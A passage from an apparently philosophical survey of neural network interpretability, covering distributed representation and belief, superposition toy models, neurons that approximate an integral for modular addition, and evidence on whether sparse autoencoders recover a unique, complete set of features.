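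To illustrate the second step, they built Network A, which had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Each input was a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for an animal and eight for the feature attributed to it. "Dogs have fur", for instance, was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions (such as "Fish have gills") and six false ones (such as "Cats have fins"). They used backpropagation, which estimates how much each weight and bias contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

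Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model of memory, a researcher could point to the added item. Networks A and B differed in many places, but none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition. Training more networks on slightly different lists would produce more sets of weights, all of which stored "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues thought these networks had nothing in common that a network theorist could describe, and called them a "chaotically disjunctive set". They could not find the part of one network that stores "Dogs have fur", and they saw nothing that would make a part of another network the same kind of part.

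The second step is slightly weaker than it may sound. A network of this shape has 73 weights and biases, but they don't all affect every answer, because a weight has no effect when its input is 0. In Ramsey and colleagues' codes, the seventh and eighth digits are 1 for dogs and 0 for cats and fish, so the eight weights leading from these two inputs affect all six propositions about dogs and none of the others. The codes also create some of the remaining overlap, since the code for fur, 00001111, combines the codes for fins and gills. So the network has a part that concerns only dogs, although no weight is reserved for one proposition about them.

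Network A stored different propositions in the same weights even though it had far more weights than propositions. It did so because backpropagation adjusts many weights at once, and nothing in the procedure assigns each proposition its own weights.

### Whether the discrete states are patterns, clusters or neither

Ramsey and colleagues considered the reply that the network stores propositions separately in some hidden way. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the system well could still erase that sentence alone. They admitted that they could not rule this out and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to find it.

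Some critics suggested that the discrete states were patterns of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and a different proposition produces a different set of values. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one pattern at a time, and only while it is processing the relevant input.

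The critics could say instead that a belief is the network's standing disposition to produce a certain pattern. A disposition persists even when it is not exercised, as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. But the same weights underlie all of Network A's dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues saw no way for one to be active while another was inactive. If Clouseau's memory were like this, we could not say whether he had relied on his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train.

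Other philosophers looked for discrete states at a coarser level. Andy Clark drew attention to *cluster analysis*, in which researchers treat each pattern of activation as a point in a space with one dimension per unit and look for groups of nearby points. Shea (2003) proposed in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that these clusters, and not the activations of single units, are the vehicles of content in a hidden layer. In NETtalk, a network that learned to convert written English into speech sounds, the clusters separated vowels from consonants, even though no output unit stood for either group.

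Shea argues for clusters by setting out criteria for a useful vehicle. It should not depend on the details of one network's weights, but it should be relevant to how the network works. Different networks trained on the same task should be able to share it, and it should help explain how they deal correctly with new inputs. Single units do badly on most of these criteria, while clusters do better because nearby points in one layer have similar effects on the next. The network will therefore usually process a new input that falls in a familiar cluster in the way that worked for earlier inputs there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that networks with different starting weights often divide up their hidden layers in similar ways. If so, the networks that store "Dogs have fur" may have more in common than Ramsey and colleagues thought.

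Clusters still don't provide all the discrete parts that common sense assumes. A cluster for dogs, or for vowels, is more like a concept than a belief, and we can't use it to identify which of Clouseau's beliefs led him to suspect the butler. Clusters also depend on one another. Shea counts points as close only relative to how widely all the points in the layer are spread, and we need a set of sample inputs to see where the clusters are. He insists that the vehicles must be identifiable from what is inside the system, even if its surroundings help us to find them. A cluster could meet that condition even if its boundary depends on where the other clusters lie.

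In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), Egan accepts that common sense treats beliefs as discrete, with the small qualification that they don't come and go strictly one at a time, since someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone must also forget that he unplugged something. But she denies that discrete beliefs need discrete parts to realise them. Ramsey and colleagues argued that because the network has no separate part for a given proposition, its representation of that proposition does nothing. This follows only if distributed representations have no effects, which Ramsey and colleagues didn't try to show.

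Egan draws a comparison with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which molecular geneticists treat as a single thing with a distinct effect on the body. To a biochemist, the chemical structure that realises the gene may be an arbitrary collection with no distinct chemical role, but we don't conclude that the gene causes nothing. She also cites a very simple network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which someone could add or delete one representation even though it was spread across the network.

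This seems to be a good defence of beliefs. It is less helpful to someone who wants to take a network apart, because it allows a belief to be real and discrete even when no piece of the network corresponds to it. Forster and Saidel's network is more relevant here. If we can change one representation and leave the rest alone, then it is discrete in the sense that Ramsey and colleagues asked for, whatever its parts look like. That makes their third step testable.

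### Three features in two dimensions

Modern interpretability researchers usually hope that the discrete parts are directions in a layer's activation space, which can outnumber the layer's neurons. A small example shows how far directions can serve as separate parts.

Suppose that a layer has only two units, with no function applied to either, and must store three features: fur, wheels and handwriting. Each gets a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

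fur = (1, 0)

wheels = (−0.5, 0.87)

handwriting = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit's activation goes up for fur and down for wheels and handwriting. The second goes up for wheels and down for handwriting. Neither unit responds to only one feature. A feature's reading is the *dot product* of its direction and the layer's activations, which we get by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. Researchers call this effect *interference*.

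| Active features | Activations of the two units | Fur reading | Wheels reading | Handwriting reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fur and wheels | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one feature is active, it reads 1, and a ReLU can turn the negative readings of the others into 0. If two are active, each reads only 0.5. If all three are active, they cancel, and the layer's output is the same as when none is active, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

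A fur reading of 0.5 is therefore ambiguous. Fur might be present at half strength, or fur and wheels might both be present at full strength. We can distinguish these cases here by using the other readings, since handwriting reads −0.25 in the first case and −1 in the second. But this means we need the readings for other features to interpret the reading for fur.

This arrangement is worthwhile only if the features are rare. Suppose each is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. The triangle goes wrong only when two or more are active together, which happens in about 0.03% of inputs. If the network stored just fur and wheels, at right angles, it would make no errors about those two but would miss handwriting in 1% of inputs, a much higher error rate. If each feature were active in half of all inputs, the two arrangements would go wrong equally often.

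Another test is whether the network could lose one feature and keep the others, as Henry lost one belief. If we ablate the fur direction by removing whatever lies along it from the layer's activations, the readings for wheels and handwriting, each presented on its own, fall from 1 to 0.75. In general, ablating one direction reduces another's reading from 1 to 1 − c², where c is their dot product. Functional discreteness is therefore a matter of degree by this test, and two directions with a dot product of 0.1 barely affect each other, since the reading falls only to 0.99.

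Another way to remove fur is to delete the weights that write it into the layer. The wheels and handwriting directions then keep their full readings, and the wheels reading is now 1 even if the picture contains fur. So whether fur is separable depends on how it is removed. Deleting the weights works because the example assumes that fur, wheels and handwriting each arrive through their own weights. Network A had no such separate weights for its propositions, and a layer deep inside a language model may have none for its features either.

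### What the toy models found

*Toy Models of Superposition* reported in 2022 that small networks learn arrangements like this triangle. Elhage and colleagues gave a network several input features, each with an importance that determined how much errors about it counted. The network had to squeeze them through a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

reconstruction = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

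Here x is the list of features, and each column of W is the direction for one feature. Wᵀ reads the features back along the same directions, and b is a list of biases.

The network had two hidden units to represent five features. When every feature was always active, it stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. These arrangements emerged during training, which placed each feature's direction according to how many others had to fit into the same space.

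Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of the space each feature had to itself. For directions of length 1, a feature's share is 1 divided by the sum of its squared dot products with every feature, including itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a share of 1. In the triangle, each feature has a share of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. In an opposite pair the share is one half, and in a pentagon it is two fifths. Adding another feature nearby can lower a feature's share even if its own direction stays the same.

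Even the direction is less independent of the others than it looks. We could rotate the whole triangle, as we did with u1 and u2, so the task fixes only the angles between the directions.

When the researchers applied a ReLU to each hidden unit, some neurons responded to single features and others to several, and neurons of the second kind became more common as features became rarer. Superposition might therefore explain a puzzling neuron that Olah and colleagues had described in a larger network, an image classifier. The neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If so, two otherwise separate features overlap in this neuron, and no hidden theme unites them. But a network can mix unrelated features in one neuron even when it has room to separate them. In the rotated version of the exclusive-or network, two units each carried a mixture of two activations, although each activation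 could have had its own unit.

A note by Anthropic, the AI company where Elhage worked, distinguishes superposition from *composition*, which is also called distributed representation. It uses examples of coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. In composition, a network might represent a red circle by activating one neuron for red and another for circles. Composition and superposition have different advantages, but they conflict. The triangle suggests that this is because composition activates several features together, and features in superposition interfere when this happens.

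Later work suggests that language models rely on superposition much more heavily than the neat polygons imply. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore varied how strongly the toy model superposed its features. When it superposed nearly all of them, its error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of hidden dimensions, across a wide range of feature frequencies. Interference would explain this, because the average squared dot product of two random directions in a space of m dimensions is 1/m. They found the same relationship between size and error in openly available language models. This supports the idea that superposition matters outside toy models, but with every feature overlapping slightly with a great many others rather than small groups of features forming tidy shapes.

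Elhage and colleagues supplied the features themselves, one for each input, so they knew in advance what the features were and how many there were. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features of language models, and the list of tokens is also known in advance. These experiments show how a network may store a given set of features, but not that a network trained on ordinary text has a definite set of features to find.

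### Neurons that add up to an integral

In superposition, each feature still has a direction. But in a network that does arithmetic, researchers have found neurons that seem to work together without dividing the task into features.

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 7 + 8 is 3 on a 12-hour clock. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) studied a small transformer trained on a version with 113 numbers. The network placed the numbers around circles and used the sines and cosines of their angles. After running every possible input, the researchers concluded that the layer of ReLU neurons was multiplying these sines and cosines together, but they could not explain how. One of them later suspected that the neurons approximated two squares, since xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. *Modular Addition Without Black-boxes* (2024) found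 a better account for a closely related network. The neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve, and each neuron supplies a thin rectangle.

A simplified version with five neurons and a 12-hour clock shows what this involves. Let α and β be the angles of the two numbers, with 30 degrees for each hour. Each neuron has its own fixed angle φ, which is 0, 72, 144, 216 or 288 degrees, and computes

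activation = ReLU((cos(α − φ) + cos(β − φ)) / 2)

It then adds to the score of every possible answer. If an answer has the angle γ, the neuron adds

activation × cos(γ − 2φ)

The network chooses the answer with the highest total score. For 1 + 1, α and β are both 30 degrees, and three of the neurons output 0. The neuron at 0 degrees outputs 0.87 and supports the answer 12 most. The neuron at 72 degrees outputs 0.74 and supports the answer 5 most. Their combined score is highest for 2, at 0.51, compared with 0.45 for 1 and 0.44 for 3.

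Neither of the active neurons favours the correct answer. It emerges because the sum over neurons approximates an integral over all angles φ. When α and β are equal,

∫ ReLU(cos((α + β)/2 − φ)) · cos(γ − 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(γ − (α + β))

The right-hand side is greatest when γ equals α + β, which is the correct answer. When α and β differ, the peak stays there but is lower. It falls to zero if the two numbers are opposite on the clock, so the five neurons can't add 4 and 10, for example. They correctly add all pairs that aren't opposite. Trained networks handle the weak cases by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

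Does the neuron at 72 degrees have a function of its own? Under the input criterion, we would name it after the sum that activates it most, 2 + 2. Under the output criterion, we would name it after the answer it most supports, 5. Both labels are accurate, but neither indicates that the neuron helps the network add correctly.

Ablation doesn't settle the matter. If we ablate the neuron at 72 degrees, the network outputs 12 for 1 + 1, so the neuron looks essential. But in a network with 100 evenly spaced neurons, ablating any one would shift the highest point by less than 5 degrees, too little to change an answer on a 12-hour clock. Judged by ablating one neuron at a time, none of the 100 would contribute anything, even though together they produce the answer.

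The neuron's function is to supply one rectangle of the integral. We can read from its own weights a formula for the rectangle's height, given any pair of numbers, but the rectangle's proper width is the gap between this neuron's angle and its neighbours'. Suppose we add an exact duplicate of the neuron at 0 degrees to the original five. Those five are unchanged, but the highest point for 1 + 1 moves from 59 degrees to 21, and the network now answers 1. To correct this, we would have to halve the outgoing weights of both the neuron and its duplicate.

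So the neuron has a response of its own, which it would keep in another network, but it supplies a rectangle only as one of a suitably spaced set. The smallest component that performs addition is the whole set. The case of h2 is different. Although h2 can't compute exclusive-or without h1, it detects something we can state in terms of the task, namely that both inputs are on. The most informative description we have of the neuron at 72 degrees is its place among the others.

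## Whether sparse autoencoders find a unique set of features

Directions in a layer's activations may be better units than single neurons, but every layer has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to choose among them. They commonly train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the layer's activations and treat the directions it learns as candidate features. If training always produced the same directions, that would be some evidence that the network itself uses them.

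### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has an *encoder*, which turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of latent activations f, and a *decoder*, which tries to rebuild x from that list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write them as

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each latent's row of W_enc and its bias determine when it activates, and its column of W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The decoder directions make up the *dictionary*. The function σ, often a ReLU, prevents negative activations.

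Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two main terms:

loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, S(f), is a penalty for using many latents, often the sum of their activations. Without this penalty, an SAE could reconstruct x perfectly by giving each neuron one latent for its positive values and another for its negative ones, and we would learn nothing new. If λ is very large, the loss is lowest when no latent activates. Between these extremes, activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

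Researchers also fix the length of each decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its direction, much as we rescaled h2 without changing the network's output.

A ReLU latent is also like h2 in that its own weights and bias determine its activation for any x. This is not true in a *TopK* autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and the latents for dogs, leashes and grass have totals of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The grass latent outputs 0. If the dog latent's total falls to 0.1, the grass latent outputs 0.6, although its own weights and total are unchanged. An exact copy of the grass latent in another dictionary could therefore activate on different inputs.

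During training, a sparse autoencoder variant called BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so whether a latent activates on one text depends partly on the other texts in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold determines which latents activate instead.

ReLU latents also depend on one another during training. The reconstruction error depends on the sum of all their contributions, so training adjusts each latent to reduce the error left by the others.

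### Whether any dictionary is complete

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (it leaves out nothing we need) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones).

To test for completeness, they trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. They then added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. If a new latent reduces the reconstruction error, it supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it increases the error, the dictionary probably represents the same thing twice, and the researchers can replace the older counterparts with the new latent instead of adding it alongside them.

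They found many latents of the first kind. About 43% of the latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary had no close counterpart in the 768-latent one. One of these activated on "make sure". The smaller dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 on other inputs to 3.29 on inputs that activated this latent, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

Leask and colleagues moved in steps from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding new latents and swapping similar ones, and the error fell on average at each step. It was still falling at 98,304 latents. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but a larger one could still be complete.

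### Einstein and the blue square

Latents in larger dictionaries seem to be less atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein from latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

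To test whether such decompositions made sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to choose the right latent from five. It succeeded 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The unexplained part of the "Einstein" direction might be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

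A more basic difficulty is that expressing one direction as a sum of others doesn't show which is simpler. The direction (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (1, 0) is also the sum of (1, 1) and (0, −1), so we need some other reason to call (1, 0) the atom.

Leask and colleagues use an example with coloured shapes to show how sparsity can favour a dictionary that doesn't match the network's features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. A dictionary with six latents can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it only needs to activate "blue square", which is sparser.

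Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the one with nine latents. If the blue and square directions are at right angles, the first dictionary activates two latents at 1 each, for a total of 2. The second activates a single latent at √2, or about 1.41. Representing combinations takes more latents, and the gap grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 latents instead of 20. Larger dictionaries have room for more combinations, which may be why making a dictionary larger doesn't reliably make its latents simpler.

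### Splitting and absorption

The best-known effect of using a larger dictionary is *splitting*, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

In *absorption*, the broad latent remains but no longer activates on some of the inputs it should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with L. This latent may stay inactive on "lion" if the dictionary also has a latent for that word, because the "lion" latent's direction can also encode the first letter.

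Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found a similar pattern in autoencoders trained on an embedding model, which represents a whole text as one vector. For each prefix, the table gives the share of inputs that activated a latent for the letter "a" in two dictionaries, and the share that activated narrower latents in the larger dictionary.

| Prefix | "a" latent, dictionary of 512 | "a" latent, dictionary of 2,048 | Latent for that prefix, dictionary of 2,048 |
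|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 96% | 24% | 87% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 89% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 78% |

The "a" latent in the larger dictionary still activated on every input that began with "ah". We would have to describe what activates it as something like "begins with *a*, unless another latent covers the case". Someone who studied this latent by itself would find a strange collection of words, and could make sense of it only by looking at the other latents.

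### Training the same autoencoder twice

Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness by training two SAEs on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same data in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights.

Since the order of latents is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose paired them to maximize their overall similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met both criteria. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

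Even with nine autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. These unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but having a clear meaning didn't guarantee that a latent would have a match. For example, one unmatched latent activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

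ReLU autoencoders shared more features with each other than TopK ones did, and overlap rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should aim for consistency and that suitable designs can achieve it. It reports an average correlation of 0.80 between matched latents in TopK autoencoders.

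This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, because it is an average correlation and they reported a share of latents. Even if both measures used the same scale, an average of 0.80 could mean that every latent had a fairly good match, or that a third had perfect matches and the rest fell just short of 0.7.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%, but few latents were close to that. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. This higher average may partly reflect the smaller dictionary and a test that compared only decoder directions.

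The unstable latents activated less often, and descriptions of them were more likely to mention fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable latents, even though four times as many were removed to allow for how rarely they activate. Barez and colleagues similarly describe frequent features with clear meanings as the stable ones.

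Gerasimov and colleagues then looked at the unstable latents as a group. Their directions lay mostly within a limited region of the activation space, and this region was much the same across seeds. The autoencoders seem to have learned different axes for the same subspace, as when we rotated u1 and u2 into v1 and v2.

We could perhaps treat the subspace as the unit instead. But by one measure the subspace takes up about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so identifying it would reveal little about any single feature.

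### Autoencoders with random directions

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations, how easy its latents are to label, how well single latents predict a concept, and whether editing latents changes the network's answers as intended. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores show that an SAE has found the right directions.

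They first used artificial data whose true features they knew. They built it from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and level of sparsity. When every feature was equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions. Three other designs recovered almost none, even though they accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

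Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, and restricted what some of them could learn. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version did almost as well as an ordinary SAE. For one SAE design, its latents scored 0.88 on how well their labels predicted their activations, compared with 0.90 for ordinary latents. It also matched or beat the ordinary SAE at editing the model's answers.

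These directions were not completely random, because a similarity of 0.8 leaves room for a learned part of length 0.6 at right angles to the starting point. Keeping the directions entirely fixed usually widened the gaps. The share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another. The best single latents still predicted concepts about as well as in an ordinary SAE, probably because a dictionary with 73,728 latents will contain some that match a given concept by chance.

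Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. But people often argue from an SAE's good scores that its directions are the ones the network uses, and that argument is weak if an SAE can get good scores with directions that have barely moved from random ones.

### Atomic interpretable units

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, try to define a good dictionary before measuring anything. They think its latents should be *atomic interpretable units* that together serve as a coordinate system for explanations. Each latent should represent one concept, no two should represent the same one, and none should go unused. The dictionary should also cover all the concepts that matter, with only a few latents active on each input.

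The researchers evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 latents to test whether the latents that contribute most to the total activation were as easy to interpret as the others. For each latent, a language model read a description and three texts, and had to rank the texts by how strongly they activated the latent. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model got it right 61.8% of the time for the most active quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs.

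The most active latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates, appearing in pairs with very similar decoder directions about 1.6 times as often as we would expect from their numbers.

In a sparse autoencoder trained on Pythia 160M, one latent activated on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They activated 316 and 57 times respectively in a sample, but only seven times together. Their decoder directions nevertheless had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the network's activations raised the score of the word "aim" by a similar amount. The latents are therefore two components if individuated by the inputs that activate them, but nearly one if individuated by their effects on the output. Zhang and Wang call this *sharding* and regard it as a fault, because an explanation would then mention the context in which a latent activates when only the shared effect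 matters.

Zhang and Wang use "atomic" in a weaker sense than Leask and colleagues do. Zhang and Wang call a unit atomic if we don't divide it any further within a chosen form of explanation, and they hold that we have to decide how fine-grained our concepts are before we can say whether a latent represents just one. "Dog" might be a single concept for one purpose and a mixture of breeds for another. Two researchers could therefore each have a dictionary of atomic interpretable units and disagree about what the units are.

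### When a sparse description is provably unique

When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations add up to the same activations. In the triangle of fur, wheels and handwriting, the activations (0.5, 0.87) are fur plus wheels. Because equal amounts of all three cancel out, the same activations are also twice fur plus twice wheels plus handwriting, or minus one times handwriting. But if we rule out negative amounts and allow at most two active features, only fur plus wheels remains.

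The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that can cancel out, which is three for the triangle. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains the general rule that if the spark is more than 2m, no activations have two different descriptions with m or fewer active features. This guarantees uniqueness for the triangle when one feature is active. When two are active, uniqueness also requires the rule against negative amounts.

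The rule assumes that we already know the dictionary, but an SAE also has to find it. Mathematicians have proved that this is possible, but only under strict conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness* cites a proof that a TopK autoencoder's features are unique, apart from order and scale, if it reconstructs every input perfectly, which real autoencoders don't do. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover all the true features if features are almost never active together and no two of their directions have a positive dot product. The triangle meets the second condition, but a space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions, so a layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, could hold at most 1,536.

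*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) has a result that identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data when the number of features is unknown. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet the usual conditions, and that their encoders may be too simple to find the solutions the theorems describe. As *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out, many of these proofs also assume that sparse features produced the data, so they can't show that a network has such features.

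Peng and colleagues accept this last point and try to make the assumption testable. They suppose that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, that no small group of these directions comes close to cancelling out, and that the features vary and combine freely. They prove that any other dictionary that describes the vectors exactly must use at least K directions for some of them, or at least 2K if the dictionary has fewer than M directions. A dictionary that matches both M and K must contain the same directions.

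The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes, so they aren't a counterexample, even though nine latents describe them with one active at a time instead of two. The theorem requires features to vary freely, but a blue square always has the same amounts of "blue" and "square". If some blue squares were pale, with half as much "blue", no single "blue square" direction could fit both kinds exactly, and the nine-latent dictionary would fail. The theorem also requires every pair of features to occur together, including blue with red. So whether a network has atoms in this sense depends partly on how varied its inputs are.

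A second theorem implies that, if the conditions hold, larger SAEs will recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. This could explain why Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders mostly recovered common features, a result they had regarded as a failure. The theorem also predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will recur in every larger one.

To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different sets of texts shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for a standard method that doesn't use sparsity. The latent for "a" became more complete again in the largest dictionaries. The temporary loss disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more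 latents at once, which suggests too much sparsity causes some of the splitting.

This is the best evidence so far that a stable set of features may exist. But both models produce embeddings, and the results may not carry over to the inner layers of models that generate text. A recurring latent may also not be an atom, since different SAEs could make the same mistake.

Even this theory leaves some directions undetermined. If every text about potatoes is also about food, we can describe such a text as one unit of "food" plus one of "potatoes", or as 1.5 units of "food" plus one of "potatoes minus half of food". The sum is the same, and each latent activates on the same texts either way. The "potatoes" direction therefore depends on how much we attribute to "food".

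The theory makes atoms relational in another sense. We can't tell from the "blue" and "blue square" directions alone that the first is an atom and the second a combination. Peng and colleagues would classify them this way because a dictionary that includes "blue" describes all the activations most concisely.

### Choosing a dictionary for a purpose

Some researchers have tried to improve SAE design instead. *Matryoshka* autoencoders arrange their latents in a hierarchy to let broad and narrow ones coexist. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a related design in which the first few latents must reconstruct the activations alone, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. A latent's position in the order is therefore not arbitrary, which makes it easier to match across seeds. But Matryoshka autoencoders were among the designs that missed most of the features in Korznikov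 and colleagues' artificial data. Zhang and Wang also found that the most active latents in Matryoshka autoencoders were harder to interpret than the rest.

Others have stopped looking for a canonical set. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and using whichever suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis and to check whether larger or smaller units explain the behaviour better.

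The pragmatic view is sensible for someone who wants to edit a model's answers, but less satisfactory for someone checking a model for dangerous features, who needs some assurance that the dictionary isn't missing any. Joshi and colleagues also point out that we can't tell from a method's success at one task when it will work elsewhere. In their view, an SAE provides a sparse description of activations but doesn't establish that this description is the only one.

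### The strong feature hypothesis

There is plenty of evidence that networks represent some things as directions. The hope of listing all of a model's features depends on a stronger claim, the *strong feature hypothesis*, which says that a network's computation consists entirely of operations on such directions, each with a meaning that people could understand. Critics have made several objections to this hypothesis.

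One difficulty is that there may be no simple concepts. If "dog" is simple, it is hard to say whether "greyhound" is also simple or a special case of "dog". Making the dictionary larger doesn't answer this, since a large enough one could have a separate latent for every text in the data. It would reconstruct everything with one latent at a time, but only by listing the examples without explaining them.

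Critics also object that a direction could have a precise function without standing for anything in the input or output. For example, a programmer might use a variable to count how many times a loop has run. Someone who didn't know the program would struggle to interpret this variable from the inputs that make it large. A network could contain similar variables, and researchers who judge latents by how easily they can label them would probably count these as failures.

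The most far-reaching objection is that a network can contain knowledge that isn't represented anywhere in it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this *tacit* representation. A chess program may choose a move because it scored best in a search through thousands of positions, although no part of the program stores that reason. Dennett also thought that a system could not rely on explicit representations alone. If it had to look up every rule before following it, it would need another rule for how to use the first, and so on. The neurons that add numbers by approximating an integral may be a small example of tacit representation, since none of them represents a step that we would recognise as addition.

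These objections affect some versions of the hypothesis more than others. Peng and colleagues' atoms could exist even if many of them had no simple meaning, because meaning plays no part in the theorem. But the theorem concerns what a layer's activations are made of, not how the network computes or uses them. A layer could therefore have a unique set of atoms while much of the computation remained tacit.

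### Missing units and absent units

Most of the negative results support the conclusion that SAEs miss the true units, but not that there are no true units to find. Most SAE designs missed nearly all of the true directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. So when SAEs trained on the same real model learn different features, they may simply have failed to find the model's true ones.

Composition and absorption are also compatible with both conclusions. The sparsity penalty can favour a single feature for "blue square" whether or not the network uses "blue" and "square" separately. Showing that there are no true units would require further evidence, such as evidence that several dictionaries describe what the network does equally well and that no other facts about the network favour one of them.

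Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data in which the true features lay within a small subspace, and SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. So even if the unstable latents from every run share a subspace but follow different axes, the network may still have preferred axes there.

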